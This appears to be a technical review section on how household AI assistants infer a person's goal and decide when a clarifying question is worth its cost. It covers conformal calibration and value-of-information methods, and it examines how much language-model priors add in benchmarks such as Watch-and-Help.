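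Suppose the kitchen assistant could also wait for one turn, at a cost of 0.6, or ask what the person wants, at a cost of 1. If the assistant knew the goal, it would choose the best help for that goal, at an average cost of 4.32.

| Option | Cost according to the rule | Cost if the person's next action reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the worktop now | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Wait, then help | 4.92 | 6.26 |
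| Ask, then help | 5.32 | 5.32 |

The rule selects waiting because the expected penalty for learning the goal that way is lower than the penalty for asking a question. If the next turn brings no evidence, it selects waiting again. Asking is the best option in the last column, but waiting is better if the person is about to take out either a pan or a cup.

To choose correctly, the assistant has to predict what it will believe after each possible answer or action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this kind of planning as future work, partly so that an assistant can ask clarifying questions.

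### When a question is worth its cost

A simpler calculation is enough when the assistant must either help now or ask. Suppose the right help costs nothing, the wrong help costs W, and a question costs c and always gets a true and complete answer. Helping with the leading goal, which has probability p, has an expected cost of W(1 − p). The assistant should ask when this is more than c, or when

p < 1 − c/W

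If wrong help has a loss of 6 and a question has a loss of 1, the threshold for helping without asking is about 0.83. After the kettle, the probability of pasta is 0.62, so fetching the pan has an expected loss of 2.27, which is more than the loss of 1 for asking, and the assistant should ask. If the loss from wrong help is only 2, the threshold is 0.50 and the assistant should fetch the pan. If the loss is 60, for instance because wrong help ruins dinner, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

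An answer's value of information is the amount it is expected to reduce the loss from wrong help. An assistant can calculate this even for questions that leave some uncertainty. "Are you making pasta?" gets a yes with probability 0.62. After a no, tea has a probability of 0.94, so the assistant brings a cup and is rarely wrong. Asking the question reduces the expected loss from 2.27 to 0.13, so it is worth 2.13, more than twice the penalty for asking.

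A question can reduce uncertainty about the goal and still have no value of information. If the assistant is 90% sure that the tea is for the person rather than a guest upstairs, asking would remove 0.47 bits of entropy, but the answer has no value if the assistant would help in the same way in both cases.

### How an overconfident prior suppresses questions

The threshold works only if the assistant's probabilities are about right. Suppose a language model gives pasta a prior of 0.95, tea 0.03, and the table and the cat 0.01 each. After the kettle, pasta has a probability of 0.92, which is above the 0.83 threshold, so the assistant fetches the pan without asking. It calculates an expected loss of 0.48. If the original kitchen prior was correct, the expected loss is actually 2.27, which is 1.27 more than the loss from asking.

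The table shows whether each prior leads to a question, and the average cost on evenings when the person fills the kettle.

| Prior | Pasta after the kettle | Decision | Cost if the kitchen prior is right | Cost if the confident prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen prior | 0.62 | Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confident prior | 0.92 | Fetch the pan | 2.27 | 0.48 |
| Confident prior, tempered (T = 2) | 0.66 | Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 |
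| Confident prior, mixed with 10% uniform | 0.85 | Fetch the pan | 2.27 | 0.48 |

With tempering, the assistant asks the question again. With mixing it does not, because the probability of pasta stays just above the threshold above which it doesn't ask. Mixing protects against extreme odds, but the decision to ask depends on how probable the leading goal is.

Asking an unnecessary question loses at most 1, the penalty for asking, while failing to ask a necessary one can lose up to 5, the difference between the penalties for wrong help and for asking. So when a developer doesn't know whether a prior is overconfident, flattening it is safer, at least when the penalty for asking is small compared with the penalty for a mistake.

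An overconfident assistant also gets fewer chances to correct itself, because it asks fewer questions. Each answer gives it a confirmed goal, and it can count these to learn what the person usually does. If it never asks, it learns only when the person corrects it or when the goal becomes obvious.

### Setting the threshold from data

A developer can also correct for overconfidence by choosing the threshold from recorded cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which does this. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each option letter. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above the threshold. The robot acts if only one is left and otherwise asks a person to choose.

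The developer sets the threshold using conformal prediction, the technique mentioned earlier for correcting interval widths. They label the right option in several hundred recorded cases, note the probability the model assigned to it, and set the threshold low enough to keep the right option in the desired share of cases, for example 85%.

Suppose a developer has records of 400 evenings on which the person filled the kettle, and the kitchen prior is right. The person then made pasta on about 249 evenings and tea on about 142. An assistant with the confident prior gave the true goal a probability of 0.92 on the pasta evenings but only 0.08 on the tea evenings. To keep the true goal on the list on at least 85% of evenings, or 340 of them, the threshold has to drop to 0.08. Pasta and tea then both stay on the list, so the assistant asks, even though its probabilities are as overconfident as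 before.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, planning succeeded in 87% of cases with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, two older language models. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters.

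In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. KnowNo and a simpler method both planned successfully in 76% of trials, but KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the simpler method at 72%. Without help, planning succeeded in 41% of trials. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10 to 24%. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, which most people would find tiresome at home.

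In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tune the language model by penalising it when its list of possible actions includes the right one and at least one other. They report that it asks for help less often than models fine-tuned by other methods, including on robots facing tasks unlike those in training.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot perceives the scene and carries out its actions properly. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help, and notes that conformal guarantees formally hold only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. It therefore also tests the methods with moved and unfamiliar objects. A household assistant would face a similar mismatch if its records came from other people's kitchens.

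Conformal prediction controls how often the true option is left out, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so a developer has to choose a stricter target for a task where wrong help ruins dinner than for one where it puts a cup in the wrong place.

### Assistants that calculate the value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model assign a probability to each possible intention and propose several closed questions. For each question, the model predicts how a person with each intention would answer and estimates the probabilities of the intentions after each possible answer. A program then calculates the expected gain from each question, subtracts its cost, and asks the one with the highest result if that result is positive.

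In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed low-stakes animal guessing with high-stakes diagnosis, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold, which was to ask questions until the model's stated confidence reached 0.90. A single threshold does badly there because a wrong diagnosis matters ten times as much as a wrong animal.

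Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free, but a developer still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of a right answer. The language model also does the updating itself, so if it is overconfident, the program will undervalue questions, as shown above.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, apply a similar calculation to household tasks in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Their system, REVOIR, plans about asking questions, which CLIPS did not. It keeps a small set of possible intentions in plain language, simulates the answer or correction that a person with each intention would give, and asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting.

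In simulated cooking tasks, where the person had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences when it saw examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, methods that asked in order to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

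REVOIR also accounts for people correcting mistakes without being asked. If the person can say "No, a cup, please" and this reduces the penalty for the wrong help to 1.5, the threshold in the kitchen example falls to 0.33, and the assistant should fetch the pan at 0.62. In a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when the simulated user could correct it.

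Reasoning models did not make this trade-off well on their own. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of to decide whether to ask. All the users in these tests were simulated. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before acting, so it could not use what it saw along the way.

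Developers can also train the model to make this decision. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the same value-of-information account and trains assistants to clarify requests within the effort users choose to spend. The training judges the assistant using details that are missing from the request and hidden from the assistant.

### Looking first, and helping only where needed

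An assistant can sometimes get the information it needs without interrupting anyone. In the kitchen, it could look for a packet of pasta on the counter before asking the person. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a language model list what it needed to know about objects on a messy surface, such as whether a cup was empty. A robot or a set of photographs then provided close-up views. On 308 objects, this method was 27.7% more accurate at choosing the most appropriate way to tidy up than deciding from an initial description of the scene. Most of the gain came from simply asking questions about the scene. Plain factual questions, such as what colour a cup was, did only about 5% worse than the full method, and answering from the original photograph instead of close-ups did about 6% worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

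However, the people who judged the right way to tidy each object agreed only 67% of the time, so some choices depend on what the owner wants and cannot be settled by looking.

A person may not want help even when the assistant is certain of their goal. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a simulated home in which a helper infers both a person's goal and their abilities, such as how high they can reach and how much they can lift. The helper's reward includes the person's feelings about being helped, so that it learns to step in only where the person would otherwise be stuck. Someone making tea might want the assistant to reach a cup on a high shelf but prefer to fill the kettle themselves. When the assistant compares possible actions, it should therefore penalize unnecessary help, even if it has inferred the right goal.

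## Measuring what a language-model prior adds in household tasks

An assistant with an accurate prior over what people usually want at seven in the evening can start helping sooner. To measure how much time a language model's prior saves, a developer has to change the prior and keep everything else the same, but most published household studies change several parts at once.

### A comparison that changes only the prior

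The developer needs recorded evenings on which the person confirmed the goal, one list of candidate goals, and one planner with a fixed β. The assistant processes each evening three times: once with a uniform prior, once with a prior based on how often each goal occurred on other evenings, and once with the language model's prior. If the language model also suggests goals or scores actions, all three runs should use the same suggestions and scores.

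Comparing the language model's prior with a uniform prior shows whether it helps, and comparing it with a frequency-based prior shows whether simple counting would have helped as much. Counts cover only the rooms and hours with records, so the test should also include some settings without records.

Accuracy is the share of evenings on which the assistant's most probable goal is the true one. The developer can measure it after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the person's actions, much as the planning-domain study did, and can also measure the bits gained over a uniform prior to check the probabilities themselves. Time to recognition is the share of the task completed before the true goal becomes the most probable and stays so. Researchers usually express the time saved as a speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. With a speedup of 25%, a task that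 takes 100 steps alone takes 80 with help.

These measures can give different results. In the cooking simulations of Ghose and colleagues, with an open list of goals, a small language model alone had the right recipe as its top guess 56.4% of the time, and BALI did 57.5% of the time without asking questions. But the small model made 13.1 mistakes per session, while BALI made 4.9. A method that used only the person's actions first guessed right 23% of the way through a session but still guessed wrong as late as 77%. Time to recognition should therefore be measured to the last wrong guess instead of the first right one.

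### Studies that vary the goal prior

The most direct claim about language models as goal priors is still in the 2023 abstract by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which gives no figures. It does not define the "structural baseline prior" that the language model improved on, which probably depended on the form of a goal and ignored the context, like the prior that favoured simple goals in the study of the mouse and the cheese. The abstract also makes its claim for priors and proposals together, and a better proposal can improve results by finding the true goal more often, even if the prior is no better. Since the aim was to model how people infer goals, the study may not have measured time saved.

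The closest published ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a description of a home and a person's actions so far and to write out ten possible goals with probabilities. Nobody labelled the true goals. For goals gᵢ with stated probabilities qᵢ, the training reward was

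R = Σ qᵢ [log P(a|gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, supplied both the action likelihood and the prior, which it based on whether each goal was plausible for a household. The last term of the reward is the entropy of the stated probabilities. For any list of goals, the reward is highest when each stated probability qᵢ equals prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, so training pushes the small model towards the posterior.

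The researchers tested versions of this system on 16 simulated episodes in VirtualHome, with three runs each. The helper's planner was the same throughout.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| MindZero | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| With a single goal instead of ten | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 17.7% |

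A task that takes the person 100 steps alone would take about 84 steps in the first row and 85.5 in the second. The researchers give no margin of error for this difference. In their separate study with 12 human participants, MindZero's speedup ranged from 7.6% to 37.5% across four tasks, so a gain of 2.1 percentage points on 16 episodes could easily be chance.

The language model's prior was used only during training. At test time the small model produces a posterior in one step, and a developer cannot swap in a different prior. The version "without the prior" still relied on a good deal of common sense from language models, because one proposed the goals and another scored the actions. The prompt also listed the five allowed task types, 11 kinds of object and five target locations. This left the prior less room to improve the results, so the ablation may understate what a prior would add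 to a system with a planner and a broad list of goals.

In MindZero, the prior mainly served to exclude absurd goals. Without it, a model can get a high likelihood score by including every object in the home in the goal, because almost any action then serves that goal. A prior that prevents this is useful even if its estimates of how often people do ordinary things are poor.

### What knowing the goal is worth

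MindZero's test tasks come from the Online Watch-and-Help benchmark. In the original Watch-and-Help, as described in the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), the helper first infers a person's goal from a recorded demonstration and then helps the person reach it in a new home. A recording of the whole task leaves little for a prior to add. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the recording, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working.

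NOPA contains no language model. A neural network trained on 6,000 simulated episodes suggests 20 goals, and a program plans for each and discards those whose plan does not include the person's latest action. Puig and colleagues found that the network greatly improved goal inference compared with drawing suggestions uniformly. This resembles the comparison between a frequency-based prior and a uniform one, except that the network's input includes how the home has changed since the start, so its suggestions already reflect what the person has done. The program also counts all surviving suggestions equally, without dividing by how likely the network was to make them. The improvement therefore reflects both knowledge of which goals are common and evidence from the person's actions.

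In the same study, a helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 129%, which is an upper limit. With its help, the task took less than half the time the person needed alone.

Smart Help, by Cao and colleagues, simulates a home where a helper assists a person who has one of three tasks, such as making coffee, and physical limits that prevent them from finishing alone. A planner that knew the person's goal completed 59.3% of the tasks, one that used a goal inferred by a trained network completed 17.8%, and one that pursued a random goal completed 4.3%. A helper that took random actions completed 7.4%. Much of the help therefore depends on identifying the goal, and pursuing a wrong goal can be worse than acting at random.

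Cao and colleagues' full system, which learned to infer goals through supervised training on simulated episodes, completed 48.3% of the tasks. The study used a language model, GPT-3.5, only in a rival method, which chose the helper's actions directly and completed 34.5%. Neither system used a language model as a goal prior, so the gap between them is not evidence against doing so.

### Cleaner tests, with priors over locations

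Two studies of household robots replaced a uniform prior with one from a language model and kept the rest of the system fixed. The priors covered object locations, not a person's goals.

The earlier one, *LaMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-3 a sentence such as "A kitchen has a plate" for each pair of a room and an object, and compared the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word. A simulated robot used these probabilities to choose which room to search first and to judge whether an apparent sighting of the object was correct. Averaged over types of object, the robot succeeded in 52.1% of searches with a uniform prior and 66.5% with the language model's. Compared with the robot's original navigation software, success rose by 33 percentage points for television sets, which people keep in a few predictable rooms, but did not rise for plants, which can be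 anywhere.

In another version, GPT-3 wrote out the order in which to visit the rooms. That version succeeded in 61.2% of searches. Much of the gain therefore came from the language model's knowledge, and a smaller part came from combining that knowledge with the camera's evidence as probabilities.

Li and colleagues also tried to recognise the steps in instructional videos, such as adding an egg when making pancakes. The task was known, and GPT-3 supplied expectations about which step follows which. These expectations are part of the action likelihood, not the goal prior. A program treated them as pseudo-counts, like the imaginary evenings described earlier, and combined them with counts from labelled videos. The gains were small. When the training videos contained no information about order, the share of steps recognised rose from 44.4% to 45.7%. The researchers tried more than 20 prompts,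 but GPT-3 still tended to return the steps in the order the prompt listed them.

*Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-TAMP, a robot system that searches for objects and moves them. GPT-4o picks the most likely room and surface for an object from a multiple-choice list, and the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters become the prior. A Bayesian filter then updates this prior each time the robot looks somewhere. A second component, the co-location model, assigns a higher probability to similar objects being close together, so seeing a banana raises the probability that an apple is nearby. It measures similarity by comparing a language model's numerical representations of short descriptions of the objects.

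In simulation, the full system cut planning and execution time by 62.7% compared with a robot that had neither component. The researchers also ran each component alone, so their contributions can be separated. The next table shows how many seconds the language model's prior saved on average over a uniform one, calculated from their published differences. Each row covers 50 simulated homes.

| Layout | Saved without the co-location model | Saved with the co-location model |
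|---|---|---|
| 4 rooms, 8 surfaces | 533 | 121 |
| 4 rooms, 16 surfaces | 545 | 70 |
| 6 rooms, 12 surfaces | 957 | 185 |
| 6 rooms, 24 surfaces | 781 | 355 |
| 8 rooms, 16 surfaces | 1,431 | 399 |
| 8 rooms, 32 surfaces | 1,092 | −51 |

The prior saved an average of 890 seconds when the rest of the robot was uninformed and 180 seconds when it was better informed. In the better-informed case, the 95% interval excludes zero in only three of the six layouts. In a single demonstration with a real robot, the uninformed version took 365 seconds, the version with only the co-location model took 112, and the version with both that model and the prior took 100. The prior still helps in most of these comparisons, but its apparent value depends heavily on how well informed the rest of the robot is. The prior and the co-location model probably also contain some of the same information, since both draw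 on language models.

### How a test can overstate the gain

Online Watch-and-Help has five types of goal: setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks. Zhang and colleagues give vastly mismatched numbers of plates and cutlery as an example of what MindZero's prior should make improbable. No table-setting goal in the benchmark has such a mismatch, because the numbers of plates, forks and glasses are always equal. In a real kitchen, someone may need three plates and one fork because the other forks are already on the table. When a designer writes the goals from common sense, a prior that encodes common sense will look better than it would in a home.

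Simulated people make the same problem worse, because a planner pursues only its assigned goal. Human participants do not solve it if the researchers choose the goals. Puig and colleagues had 10 people control the character in the simulator, and the MindZero study had 12, but all of them worked on tasks from the test set. *GOMA* (2024), a study of when an assistant should speak to a person in VirtualHome, used four of the same five types of goal, with a planner playing the person in its simulations. Agreement among studies that share goals and a simulator is weak evidence about real households.

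A language model may also have seen the benchmark during training. Watch-and-Help dates from 2021, and the code for NOPA and MindZero is online. A model released later could have learned which goals the simulator uses, and this would look like knowledge of people. None of these studies tests for this, but a developer could do so by writing new goals after the model's release, much as the statistical study described earlier used house sales too recent for the models to have memorised. Training and test data can also overlap within a study. Zhang and colleagues state that MindZero's training and test apartments differ, but their appendix lists one apartment in both sets.

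A uniform prior can be too weak a baseline. The five types in Online Watch-and-Help contain 12, 315, 315, 18 and 1 distinct goals. A uniform prior over all 661 gives 95% of its probability to the dishwasher and fridge tasks, because they allow the most combinations of objects. If the five types are in fact equally common, and so are the goals within each type, getting snacks happens on 20% of occasions, but the uniform prior gives it 0.15%. A prior that gave each type 20% and divided it evenly within the type would then gain about 2.2 bits over the uniform one, without any knowledge of when people stock fridges or who lives in the home. A language model's prior should also have to beat this type-balanced prior.

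### Whether the gain shrinks as the person acts

Under Bayes' rule, a good prior matters less with each informative action. To see how quickly, suppose a person's only possible goals are making pasta and making tea, they make pasta on 80% of evenings, and the assistant's prior gives pasta 0.80. As in the earlier examples with β = 1, each action favours the true goal by a factor of 2.7 with probability 0.73, and otherwise favours the other goal by the same factor. The table shows how often the most probable goal is correct, counting ties as half right. In the last column, the assistant has the same prior but the person makes tea on 80% of evenings.

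| Actions seen | Uniform prior | Prior that fits the household | Same prior, household that prefers tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

A prior that fits adds 30 points before any actions are observed, 7 after one action, and about 1 after nine. The loss from a prior that does not fit grows from 30 points to 53 after one action, because one action is too little evidence to overturn odds of 4 to 1. The loss is still 10 points after nine actions.

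The limited published evidence agrees with the prediction, but nobody appears to have published this curve for a language model's goal prior against a uniform one. Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy over the course of a task for the complete MindZero, but report only the overall speedup for the version without the prior. Puig and colleagues found that NOPA inferred goals more accurately than its rivals early in tasks, when learned expectations should help. In the gem game, a spoken instruction, another source of early information, also became less useful as the person acted.

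The prior can affect how much time an assistant saves even when it doesn't affect final accuracy. By the ninth action the assistant identifies the goal with either prior, but the person may have already done most of the work. This is a reason to report speedup as well as accuracy. It is also a reason to report episodes in which the assistant's first guess was wrong separately, because a single average can hide a few long delays from wrong guesses among many small savings.

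### Tests with deliberately unusual goals

A developer can test the case in the last column with goals that the language model ranks low but the planner can explain well, such as feeding the cat at seven or laying three plates with a single fork. Each unusual goal should have an ordinary partner that takes about as many steps in the same home, so that task length does not cause a difference in accuracy. The unusual goals have to be on the candidate list, because otherwise errors could come from their absence rather than from the prior.

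The test should count how many contradicting actions the assistant needs to see before the true goal becomes the most probable. The formula in the section on contradicting actions gives the expected number. If the assistant needs far more, the prior may be affecting the likelihoods, or the language model may be doing the updating and giving the person's actions too little weight. If the true goal never becomes the most probable, its prior may be zero. The test can also show the effects of the wrong help in the meantime, such as a pan of water left boiling while the person is feeding the cat.

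Kim, Arora and colleagues ran a version of this test for locations on CoCo-TAMP, placing objects at random in five simulated homes so that common sense no longer predicted where anything was. The versions that updated their beliefs with Bayes' rule completed every task, including the versions that started from the language model's prior. The version in which GPT-4o did the updating failed in three of the five homes, after more than 100 attempts at a new plan. Five homes are a small sample, and random placement only makes the prior uninformative. A harder test would put objects where the prior gives them the lowest probability.

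The weight of unusual goals in an overall average should not depend on how often the developer happened to include them. In the invented example, some households prefer pasta, as the prior expects, and the rest prefer tea. After one, three, five or nine actions, the assistant is more accurate on average with the 0.80 prior if fewer than about one household in nine prefers tea, and with a uniform prior if more do. A benchmark in which every simulated person has typical goals sets the share of households that prefer tea to zero.
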